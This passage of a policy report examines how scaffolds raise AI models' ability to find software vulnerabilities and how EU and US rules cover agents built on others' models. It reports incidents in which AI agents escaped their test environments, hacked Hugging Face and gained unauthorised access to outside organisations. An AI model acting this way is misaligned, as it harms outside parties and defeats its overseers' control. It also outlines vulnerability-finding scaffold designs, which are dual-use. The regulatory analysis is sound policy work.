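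Epoch AI's review separated exploiting known flaws from discovering new ones. On tests that mostly measure exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on discovery is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities found rose to 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in free use of the model, and this extra spending may explain some of the increase. In curl, a code library that several other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

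If spending explains much of the increase, older models could already have found many of the flaws, and developers underestimated them. This would be an elicitation failure involving the older models, not Mythos Preview. Several researchers have tested the idea by trying other models on the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

Stanislav Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that small, cheap models recovered much of Mythos Preview's analysis when given the relevant piece of code. Fort founded AISLE, a company that finds vulnerabilities with AI, and so has an interest in the result. The forum post *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that this result did not show that a cheap model could make the same discoveries when given a large program. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a harder test, for which Fort built a simple scanner. The scanner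 has a model write a security briefing on each file, search the file for flaws and then review its own findings several times. The prompts contain advice about common flaws in C code.

Two other teams tested public models on the same flaws without Fort's scanner. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, another company that sells code scanning, simply asked the models to find the vulnerability. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), David and Gervais used an agent with tools for reading and searching code. In every test below, the model received the file that contained the flaw. A success means that the model identified the flaw itself, and Semgrep also required the flaw to be the model's main finding.

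| Test | Flaw in FreeBSD | Flaw in OpenBSD |
|---|---|---|
| Fort: purpose-built scanner, six models | 13 of 18 runs | No result reported |
| Semgrep: plain prompt, five models | 2 of 40 runs | 1 of 40 runs |
| David and Gervais: agent with search tools, three models | 4 of 9 runs | 0 of 9 runs |

The rows mix different models, but GPT-5.4 appears in two of them. It found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs with Fort's scanner and in two of eight runs with Semgrep's plain prompt. This fits the view that a purpose-built scaffold brings out an ability that a simple test would miss. However, there were so few runs that chance could explain the difference, and the two companies scored the answers differently.

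The flaws also differ in difficulty. David and Gervais describe the FreeBSD flaw as the most direct of the six they tested, because the dangerous copying of data is visible in one place. The OpenBSD flaw requires following the state of a network connection through many steps. Across all six flaws, their three models succeeded in only 6 of 54 attempts. David and Gervais set tight limits of 20 rounds and 15 minutes per stage, and two of the models were old. The paper lists one of them as Claude Opus 4.7, but the identifier it gives belongs to a version of Claude from May 2025. The low score is therefore a poor guide to what a determined builder could have achieved in 2026.

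Finding a flaw in a given file is also much easier than finding it among thousands of files. Fort ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, and got hundreds of possible flaws. Reviewers examined the 30 to 40 most promising ones and found several real bugs, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one. Fort's experiments cost less than $100 in total in model fees. Fort found that the scanner usually stopped reporting the known flaw after it was fixed, but did not check how often the scanner raised other false alarms. That frequency determines how much human work each discovery takes.

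Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test for AISLE in *HoF-Bench*. They tested ten cheap models on 95 real flaws that AISLE's own system had discovered, again supplying the right files. The best model found 65 of them in four passes. Each model found between 12 and 20 more flaws in four passes than in one.

Mixing models helped further. Twelve passes divided among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, while four passes of the best single model found 65 for $128. Model-level testing tends to miss this gain because each developer tests its own model, while a builder can combine models from several developers so that some find flaws that others miss.

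An AI system had already found the flaws in *HoF-Bench*, and nine of the eleven that no model found in the test were in C, the language of much critical software. The results support only the limited conclusion that cheap models in simple scaffolds can find many real flaws once someone has narrowed the search. Fort goes further in the discussion under *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* and claims that AISLE's full system matches and sometimes surpasses Mythos Preview at discovering unknown flaws. Outside researchers could not compare the two directly, because they had no access to Mythos Preview.

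### Whether testing the model well is enough

Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that scaffolds do not change the risk much, because the base model still limits what they can achieve. If the objection is right, regulators should focus on making developers test the few base models thoroughly, and the many companies that build on them need little attention.

The best evidence for the objection comes from exploit writing. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, one of the most capable Chinese models, got less than half of Mythos Preview's score on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on real browser flaws. None of the experiments with cheaper models showed a scaffold closing this gap. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, AISLE's researchers acknowledged that building working exploits might require a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

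Goemans and colleagues reply that the limit set by the best model is only part of the danger. Scaffolds and inference compute also raise what people can do with cheaper models, so more people can reach a given ability even if the maximum stays the same. They cite a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen that performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini after researchers found a better way to use computation on each answer. One of the models that found the FreeBSD flaw when run in Fort's scanner is small enough to run locally, and its weights are public, so no developer can restrict it or monitor its use.

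The reply is more convincing for discovering flaws than for exploiting them. An attacker needs both skills, so cheap models' limited ability to write exploits still offers some protection, even where a scaffold makes them good at discovery. This protection may not last long. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 perform similarly on cyber tasks to American models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag holds, a developer that finds a dangerous ability in its own model and restricts access gives defenders some months to repair their software before other people can get the same ability elsewhere.

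## What EU and US rules require of agents built on someone else's model

In the EU, the AI Act and a voluntary code set out what frontier model developers must test and report. In the US, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers, and six large companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House.

To see how these rules apply to the twenty-person firm, suppose the developer trained its model with $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, earns billions of dollars a year and has signed the EU's code. The firm sells its agent in the EU and in all three states, earns $5 million a year and has never changed the model's weights.

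### Models and systems in the AI Act

The AI Act has one set of duties for general-purpose AI models and another for AI systems. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into many products. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Legally, a model becomes a system once someone adds components such as a user interface.

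The Act calls a company a "provider" if it develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name. In the example, the developer is the provider of the model and the firm is the provider of the system. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers anyone who places a model or system on the EU market, wherever they are based.

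Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Most must also keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and give separate documentation to companies that build on the model. The Commission's *General FAQ* says the documentation for these companies includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements for integration, and the type and origin of its training data.

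The firm therefore receives information from the developer but has no matching duty to tell the developer what it has built. To find out about the firm's debugger, its private collection of past vulnerabilities or its two hundred runs per job, the developer has to ask, require disclosure in the contract or infer them from how the firm uses the model.

### The compute presumption and designation

The heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations.

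A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, so notice may be due before training ends. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it has to supply evidence. The Commission's guidelines advise including the tools the model is likely to use and the expected length of its context window. The developer cannot rely on safeguards at this stage, because a model that needs them still poses the risk.

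The count covers all computation that adds to the model's abilities before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating private training data, even if the developer discards most of that data. It excludes testing and customers' use of the finished model, such as the firm's runs. A scaffold's computation counts only if the developer uses the scaffolded agent to produce training data and then trains on it. Some of the scaffold's benefit then ends up in the weights, where the developer's tests can detect it.

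The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The model's capabilities or impact must be equivalent to those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a model's autonomy and use of tools can decide whether it meets this test.

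Under the Act, a scaffold comes closest to triggering extra duties through designation. In an earlier example, a model below the threshold performed in the firm's scaffold like one above it. The Commission could consider the model's performance with tools and designate it.

However, the duties would then fall on the model's developer, not on the firm whose scaffold made the model more capable. The Commission would also have to find out about the agent, which no rule requires anyone to report. And because the comparison is with the most advanced models, the standard rises as they improve. A cheap model that becomes good at finding vulnerabilities when it is placed in the right scaffold may be dangerous and still be well behind the most advanced models.

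The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's code worried instead that the threshold would soon cover too many models. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They urged the Commission to update the threshold and explore criteria other than compute, including capabilities. Capability tests could in principle account for scaffolds.

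### When a builder becomes a model provider

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' practical test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

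A third of the training compute for the developer's model is about $6.7 \times 10^{25}$ operations. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, that much chip time would cost about $47 million, or more than nine years of the firm's revenue. If the firm does not know the model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold falls to a third of $10^{25}$, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which would cost about $2.3 million. The firm could then become a model provider after a modification one twentieth as large.

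The firm's scaffold stays at zero under either version. Even if the firm paid to fine-tune the model through the developer's servers, it might not count as the modifier, because the guidelines say that this can depend on who controls the weights, and the firm doesn't control them.

The reason given in the guidelines for the one-third test is that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. The developer may also be unable to foresee how a scaffold will change it, especially if the scaffold draws on private data, as the firm's does. The reason for giving the builder duties may therefore apply to the firm, although the test does not.

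Lowering the fraction would not close this gap, because a scaffold that leaves the model's weights unchanged uses no training compute and would fall below any threshold. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over what the Act means. But a court would have to interpret modifying a model very broadly to include such software.

The Commission set a high threshold for treating a company that modifies a model as a provider because it wants companies to adapt existing models without taking on the paperwork of a frontier developer. Its FAQ says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The guidelines acknowledge that few modifications may currently meet the threshold and describe it as mainly forward-looking.

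### What the Code of Practice requires of the developer

Developers can show that they comply with the Act's duties on models by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice or by other adequate means. The code's Safety and Security Chapter covers only providers of models with systemic risk, so it does not apply to the firm, which provides an AI system.

The chapter nonetheless makes scaffolds part of the developer's risk assessment. Its introduction says that this assessment should include, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the system architecture, other software that may incorporate the model and the computing resources available at inference. It also lists automated vulnerability discovery, the ability that the firm sells, as an example of the cyber risks that every signatory must assess.

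The terms on elicitation are fairly demanding. Developers commit to using techniques that are at least state of the art, which the chapter defines as going beyond accepted best practice. It suggests adapting the scaffold, the tools and the computation at test time, as well as fine-tuning the model and improving the prompts. At a minimum, developers must:

- match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study
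- match the expected conditions of use, for example with equivalent scaffolds and tools.

When assessing the expected conditions of use, the developer must consider products that it plans to build on the model. It must also consider products that already run on similar models, if it knows about them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model. If the firm's agent ran on last year's model and the developer knew how it worked, this year's tests should include something like it. Many companies have built vulnerability-finding agents with debuggers, so a developer could hardly call that kind of scaffold unforeseeable. It could more plausibly call the contents of the firm's private collection unforeseeable.

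The chapter also treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations, which is longer than the one or two weeks METR usually needs. Test teams must have enough computation for long and repeated runs, and enough engineering support to fix bugs and refusals that artificially lower the score (METR calls these "spurious failures").

But the chapter does not specify the resources of the attacker whom testers should imitate when they assess misuse. For theft of the weights, developers must plan for groups that include outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A similar figure for misuse would make developers' elicitation easier to compare. Without one, a developer that gives the model 12 attempts at each task and another that gives it 200 could both claim to have matched the relevant attacker.

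Developers must also add a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable, to allow for later gains in capability and for tests that failed to bring out everything the model could do. Davidson and colleagues proposed this buffer, but the chapter leaves its size to the developer.

### The developer's reports after release

The developer sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases the model, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office has an interim report and agrees that the developer is acting in good faith. The full report must explain how the developer elicited the model's abilities and what it assumed about the systems that would use the model. It must also include all test results relevant to systemic risk, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A regulator could therefore see that the developer had used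 a simple scaffold and twenty runs.

The developer must update the report if something materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. The chapter's examples include access to more tools, more inference compute and a material change in the systems that use the model. For its most capable models, the developer must also send an update every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or another exception applies. The developer would probably have to update the report if it learned that the firm's agent was finding serious flaws that the developer's own tests had missed.

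The model's developer may never learn this. The chapter requires monitoring after release and suggests watching code repositories, public forums and social media, much as Goemans and colleagues recommend. If a developer sells its own agent, it must monitor the model inside that agent. It must also keep a detailed description of how other companies' products use the model, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware". The firm that built the agent publishes nothing about its scaffold and would rather not describe it to a supplier that might become a competitor.

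The firm's prompts, tool requests and tool results all pass through the model developer's servers. Logs of this traffic, which researchers lack, might reveal much of how the agent works. Whether the developer may read them depends on its contract with the firm and on privacy law. The developer has no such logs for models that builders run on their own machines.

### Whether the firm's agent is high-risk

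The Act's main duties for systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. These duties include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and registration in an EU database. A system can be high-risk because its purpose is on a list covering eight areas, such as employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

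Finding software vulnerabilities is not on the list. The nearest entry covers safety components used to run critical infrastructure, but it probably excludes an agent that checks a power company's software. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the term "safety component" to systems intended by the provider to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A recital in the original Act's explanatory introduction also says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count.

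The firm's agent is therefore probably not high-risk. It could become high-risk if a customer connected it to a water plant's safety controls and let it shut down equipment. The customer would then normally become the system's provider and take on the duties itself, because it gave the agent a high-risk purpose.

This classification depends on a system's purpose, but the danger from the firm's agent depends on its capabilities. A mediocre program that ranks job applicants is high-risk because of its purpose, while an agent that can break into most of the software it examines is not high-risk if its maker sells it for repairing that software. For most products, this is a sensible way to limit paperwork. The European Commission reports an estimate, made when it proposed the Act, that 85% of AI systems would have no requirements.

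Even high-risk systems will not have these duties until 2 December 2027 if they are on the list, or 2 August 2028 if they are in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, but the Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by the new dates can stay there without meeting the requirements until their design changes significantly. An agent whose scaffold changes every few weeks could lose that exemption quickly.

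In the meantime, the firm has a few minor duties, none of which requires a report on what the agent can do. It must take steps to support its staff's knowledge of AI. Since 2 August 2026, it has also had to tell people they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, as it would be to an engineer who bought an AI agent. It may have to put machine-readable marks on the text the agent generates.

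### Which authority supervises the agent

The AI Office supervises every general-purpose model. It also supervises systems built on such a model if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both. The Omnibus exempts some of these systems from this supervision, including those in regulated products. If unrelated companies developed the model and the system, a national authority usually supervises the system.

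OpenAI's Codex, which runs on OpenAI's own models, therefore falls under the AI Office. If the firm built its agent on the same model, a national authority would supervise the agent and the AI Office would supervise the model. The two agents might have similar abilities, but the AI Office, which has the Model Report and the technical staff, would directly supervise only Codex.

The national authority can ask the AI Office to request the developer's technical documentation on its behalf. This helps in an investigation, but the firm sends the authority no regular reports, and someone first has to notice a reason to investigate. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says that effective enforcement depends on member states designating their authorities properly and giving them enough resources.

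The same notice describes a channel for builders to report suspected violations by the developers of the models they use. The firm could use it to complain that the developer's documentation was inadequate. The notice mentions no channel for a developer to warn the authorities that a customer had built something dangerous, although a developer that signed the Code would have to report a serious incident.

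### When an agent causes harm

Suppose one of the firm's customers points the agent at a rival's network and the agent breaks in. The Code's safety chapter requires the developer to send an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death. The report must describe the chain of events that led to the harm, including indirect causes.

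The firm has no duty to report the break-in under the AI Act, because its agent is not high-risk. The developer must tell companies that build on its model about any direct reporting channels, but those companies can choose whether to use them. Other EU law may still apply. For instance, the Cyber Resilience Act requires software makers to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting, but an agent that attacks someone else may have no such flaw.

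The first enforcement action shows how these rules work when one company makes both the model and the agent. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over models in August 2026. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had voluntarily disclosed documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

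*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One possible reason is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A developer that runs an unreleased model in an internal agent can argue that it has not yet placed anything on the market.

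The Commission's guidelines treat a model as on the market if its developer uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. An agent that writes most of the code for a commercial product might meet this condition, though one used in a one-off security test probably would not. The guidelines also start the model's lifecycle at the beginning of its main training run, so once the duties apply, they cover work both before and after release.

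If the AI Office's powers are uncertain even here, it would have more trouble investigating an incident involving the firm's agent. It could ask the developer about the model, but a national authority would have to ask the firm about the scaffold, and the interaction between the model and the scaffold might have caused the incident.

### California's SB 53

The US has no federal law like the AI Act. The revoked 2023 executive order set its threshold at $10^{26}$ operations, and the state laws that followed also focus on companies that train frontier models.

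California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting later fine-tuning and other material changes by the developer. A frontier developer is a company that has itself used, or intends to use, that much computation to train a model. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue.

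The firm meets neither condition. Even heavy fine-tuning would not meet the first, which requires the firm to use more than $10^{26}$ operations of its own. In the EU, modifying the same model with a third less computation than that could be enough to make the firm a provider.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require them to hire an independent auditor. They can face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

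SB 53's duties apply only to frontier models, which the law identifies by the computation used in training. The law defines an AI model more broadly, as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. This is close to the AI Act's definition of an AI system, and on its own it could describe the firm's whole agent, including its scaffold. But a scaffold adds no training computation, so the broad definition does not change the firm's duties.

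Scaffolds affect the developer's duties indirectly. Under California's SB 53, deploying a model includes making it available for others to combine with other software, so selling access to a firm that builds an agent on the model counts as deployment. The developer has to describe how it assesses catastrophic risk. Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, however, SB 53 doesn't require it to match the scaffolds that customers or attackers are likely to use. A developer could test its model in a basic scaffold, say so in its framework and comply.

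### Incidents and internal agents in California

SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They also include some smaller events, such as a developer losing control of a frontier model in a way that injures someone.

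If the firm's agent broke into a hospital's network and caused $50 million of damage but no injuries, the developer would probably not have to report the incident in California, but it would have to report it within five days under the EU's Code.

The law also excludes harm caused by a frontier model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. This exclusion is fair to a developer whose model only wrote the email that accompanied an attack, but it is harder to apply to an agent. In the earlier example with invented figures, the firm's tools and data made success twenty times as likely, but there would have been no success without the model. A court would probably find a material contribution, though the developer could argue that most of the added danger came from the firm.

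SB 53 deals more clearly than the AI Act with agents that developers use internally. Large developers must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of these risks every three months, unless they arrange another schedule. The law therefore covers an unreleased model that runs the developer's own research in a powerful scaffold.

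### New York, Illinois and the White House accord

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's approach, with the same compute and $500 million revenue thresholds. Large frontier developers must register with the state, publish safety frameworks, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million.

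Illinois's SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and applies to large frontier developers. From 2028 they will need an independent audit every year, which no other state requires. An auditor could compare a developer's tests with how customers use its model and find that the test scaffolds were too simple. But the audit covers the developer, and a firm that built an agent on the developer's model would not have to open its code to anyone.

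The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could require the companies to test their models in strong scaffolds or to monitor what customers build, but a firm that builds an agent on one of their models would still not be a party to the accord.

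The accord and the state laws all depend on what the large developers know. If the developer does not know what the firm's agent can do, no state authority will learn it from the developer's reports.

### Whether the existing definitions are enough

The European Commission considers the AI Act's existing definitions sufficient to cover agents. An agent usually contains a general-purpose model and usually counts as an AI system, so the rules for both apply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary and has invited bids for technical help, including with evaluating agents' safety and security.

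This is convincing as a matter of definition. The developer's product is a model and the firm's is a system, and the Act has a category for each. A separate legal category for agents would also be hard to define, because the line between an agent and an ordinary chatbot with tools is blurred. Companies would have a reason to design products that fall just outside it.

Critics can point to the boundary between the two categories, which Sun and colleagues found ambiguous in many of the policy documents they reviewed. The boundary matters more when different authorities supervise each category. The lawyers who doubt that the Act covers the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic have raised a separate problem about when the duties begin.

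The firm's case shows a gap that clearer definitions would not close. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk from the capabilities of models, and model providers must assess it. It defines high-risk systems by their purpose. Both definitions can miss a dangerous ability that appears only when a model runs in a particular scaffold. The model's developer may be unable to foresee that ability, and the firm, which knows about it, has no duty to measure or report it.

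How serious this is depends on how well the Code works. If developers test with scaffolds as good as those of their most skilled customers, leave a sufficient margin and watch how people use their models, the AI Office will learn about most dangerous abilities without hearing from the firm. There is some reason for optimism, because the evidence shows that competent general-purpose scaffolds usually perform similarly. The Code is least likely to work for products that use private data, unusual scaffolds or a combination of models from several developers. US state laws give less assurance because they set no standard for elicitation.

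The table shows what an authority would learn about the firm and its agent under each regime, assuming the agent is not high-risk and has caused no serious harm.

| Regime | What the developer provides | What the authority learns about the firm |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act and Code: model rules | Model Report, elicitation methods, updates, incident reports | Whatever the developer knows and includes |
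| AI Act: system rules | Documentation for the firm | Nothing, unless it investigates |
| California SB 53 | Framework, release reports, summaries of internal risks, incident reports | Nothing directly |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Registration, framework, incident reports | Nothing directly |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Annual independent audit, from 2028 | Nothing, unless the audit covers customers' use |
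| White House accord | Safety team and outside auditor | Nothing directly; standards are still to come |

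## Placing duties on deployed systems, and what that would cost

The twenty-person firm knows more than anyone else about what its agent can do, but current rules require almost nothing of it. A system-level duty would apply to the agent itself and fall on whoever builds or operates it. The basic case for this approach, as the United Nations University gives it, is that testing a model alone is not enough to assess a deployed agent.

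Legislators who want to place a reporting duty on deployed systems have to decide which systems it covers, who reports, what the report contains and when a change to the system requires a new report. Each decision affects the cost, because there are many more agents than models and builders change agents much more often.

### Systems that add significant capability

Goemans and colleagues doubt that requiring providers of language-learning apps or customer service agents to adopt frontier safety practices would be feasible or useful. They would focus instead on systems that add significantly to the base model's capabilities, such as a coding assistant that is much more capable than the model it runs on. The builder of such a system could run evaluations and add safeguards, as model developers do now. They consider this especially important for systems designed for coding, AI research or cybersecurity.

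The firm's agent would probably qualify, but the proposal is circular in practice. A regulator can't know whether an agent adds significantly to its model without testing the agent, and narrow coverage was supposed to spare most builders from testing. Goemans and colleagues accept that the relevant companies are hard to identify among so many, and they don't propose a method.

A short screening test could solve part of this problem, much as a training-compute threshold selects models for a closer look. Suppose there are 1,000 agents on the market and 20 of them add significant capability. A test that detects 80% of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would select 16 of them and 49 others. The regulator would then need full tests of 65 agents instead of 1,000, but it would miss four of the 20, and every builder would still have to run the short test.

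The regulator also needs a baseline. Almost every agent adds a great deal to a model with no scaffold, so a standard scaffold is a fairer comparison. Zhang and colleagues describe a minimal experiment that would work here, in which two models each run in two scaffolds on the same tasks with the same stopping rules. These are invented scores for the firm:

| | Standard scaffold | Firm's scaffold | Gain |
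|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Model B | 35 | 45 | 10 |

If the law set the limit at 15 points, the firm's agent would be covered on Model A and exempt on Model B. The firm would have to repeat the measurement whenever it changed models.

A large gain does not always mean a dangerous agent. A scaffold that raises a cheap model's score from 10 to 40 adds more than the firm's scaffold does, but the resulting agent is only as capable as Model A in a standard scaffold. If the duty is meant to fill gaps in what regulators know, the best baseline may be the highest score in the model developer's report, because an agent that beats this score on the same test has shown an ability that the developer did not report.

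### Domain, sales and autonomy

Because measuring gain is expensive, legislators may prefer a trigger they can check without running tests. They could list sensitive domains, such as vulnerability discovery, and cover every product sold for use in them. This would cover the firm immediately. It would also cover weak products and miss general-purpose coding agents that can find vulnerabilities but are not advertised for it.

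Sales are even easier to check, and a sales threshold exempts the companies least able to pay for compliance. But sales measure how widely people use a product, which affects how much harm it could do, but they don't measure what the product can do. If a law for builders copied California's $500 million revenue threshold, a firm with $5 million in revenue would be exempt, however capable its product.

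The AI Agent Index selects agents partly by prominence. Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidates. To be included, an agent had to be autonomous and general-purpose. It also had to have high public interest, such as 10,000 searches, or come from a company that was worth at least $1 billion or prominent in AI. These criteria are sensible for an index of important products, but they would miss an unusually capable agent from a small company.

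Autonomy is a more natural trigger for a law about agents, and several frameworks grade it by level. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) object that agents differ from chatbots in structure rather than degree, because an agent runs in a loop with tools. They argue that a definition limited to levels 4 and 5 would create a safe harbour for level 3 agents, which already plan and carry out many steps with tools.

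Autonomy levels are also hard to assign. Staufer and colleagues place ChatGPT Agent anywhere from level 2 to level 4, depending on the task. Agents made with HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for automating business work, are at levels 1 to 3 while a customer designs them and at level 5 once they run automatically. Still, Osmond and Jego go too far in rejecting degrees of autonomy. An agent that needs approval for every command is less dangerous than one that needs none, even if both run in the same loop. A law that covered every model that runs in a loop with tools would also cover nearly every agent.

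| Trigger | How a regulator checks it | Whether it covers the firm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Stated purpose of the product | Yes, if the list includes vulnerability discovery | Misses general-purpose agents with the same ability |
| Sales | Company accounts | Only if the threshold is below $5 million | Unrelated to ability |
| Autonomy | Tools, loop and required approvals | Yes | Covers too many agents, or exempts some by level |
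| Measured gain | Tests with and without the scaffold | Probably | Requires testing to decide who must test |

A combination would probably work best. Builders in listed domains would run a short screening test, and only those with high scores would have to do more. This would cover the firm at a reasonable cost, but it would miss a dangerous ability in a domain that nobody had thought to list. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) acknowledges that any rule that covers only some builders makes it very difficult to capture all the risks.

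### Builders and operators

The firm designs its agent, so it is the obvious party to report on it. Responsibility is harder to assign for other products, such as HubSpot's Breeze. HubSpot supplies the templates and connects them to a model, while its customers fill in the instructions and decide which actions need approval. Staufer and colleagues describe such an agent as a joint product in which neither party fully controls or sees what the other contributes.

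The duty could be divided along the same lines. The builder would report the design, the default settings and the parts that operators may change. Most operators would have nothing to report, because the duty would apply to them only if they went beyond those limits, for example by connecting an agent designed for isolated machines to a live hospital network.

Companies might also split up a product to avoid the duty. The firm could sell only its scaffold, have a partner sell the collection of past vulnerabilities, and tell customers to rent the model themselves. Sun and colleagues describe how Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, similarly told regulators that its algorithm was neutral because it was separate from its database of faces. Legislators could respond by placing the duty on any company that markets components for use together.

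### A record of the scaffold

A regulator who knows which model the firm uses still knows little about the agent. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) proposes a standard record of which model ran in which scaffold. It divides the scaffold into eight components. Each appears in many systems, can fail separately from the others, and could affect capability, safety, cost or how easy the agent is to audit. The table applies this list to the firm's agent.

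| Component | What it controls | Possible entry for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and planning | How the agent divides the work and when it stops | Splits the code into pieces and repeats the search 200 times |
| Context and memory | What the model receives and what the agent keeps | Supplies code and matching reports from a private collection |
| Tool and action interfaces | What actions the agent can take | Code search, debugger, program runner |
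| Operational knowledge | Standing instructions and procedures | Advice on which kinds of flaw to look for |
| Sandboxing | Technical limits on files, networks and processes | Isolated machine with no internet access |
| Permission model | Which actions are automatic, need approval or are forbidden | Runs the customer's program automatically but needs approval to contact a server |
| Verification, evaluation and observability | Checks on outputs, and logs | Keeps findings that crash the program every time, and saves the crash logs |
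| Execution runtime and lifecycle management | Saved states, retries and time limits | Retries failed tool calls and stops after eight hours |

Some of these components look similar but can fail in different ways. Sandboxing limits what the agent can technically reach, while the permission model determines what it may do within those limits without asking. An agent in a secure sandbox can still delete the customer's files if no rule requires approval, and strict approval rules will not contain a process that has escaped its sandbox. A report with a single entry for "security" would not show which protection was missing.

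Every record would also contain the scaffold's name and version, the exact model in each role and a list of the parts that may change. Gertler and colleagues call this the mandatory core, and individual industries could add their own fields to it. They developed the eight components mainly from coding agents, so the components suit the firm but may need changes for agents that do other kinds of work.

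Zhang and colleagues propose a similar Harness Card with seven layers: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. They designed it for benchmark results, so that a reader comparing two scores can see whether the scaffolds differed. They would not require a common scaffold, because that would rule out the gains from better ones. They also want evaluators to report how the agent behaved during the test. One measure is the recovery rate, the probability that an agent returns to useful work within a given number of steps after an error.

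Neither document would show how dangerous the firm's agent is. A regulator who reads that the agent has a debugger and makes 200 runs still doesn't know how many flaws it finds, so the duty would have to cover test results too. The scaffold record would show which version of the agent produced those results and give the model's developer enough detail to build a similar agent for its own tests.

The record also matters for interpreting safety tests. Gertler and colleagues cite preliminary experiments that OpenAI ran after its models escaped their test environment in July 2026. The models' measured tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran in a production scaffold with a production system prompt instead of the research setup. This figure comes from the developer and one test, but if it is even roughly right, a safety result without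 a description of the scaffold could be badly misleading.

### What builders disclose now

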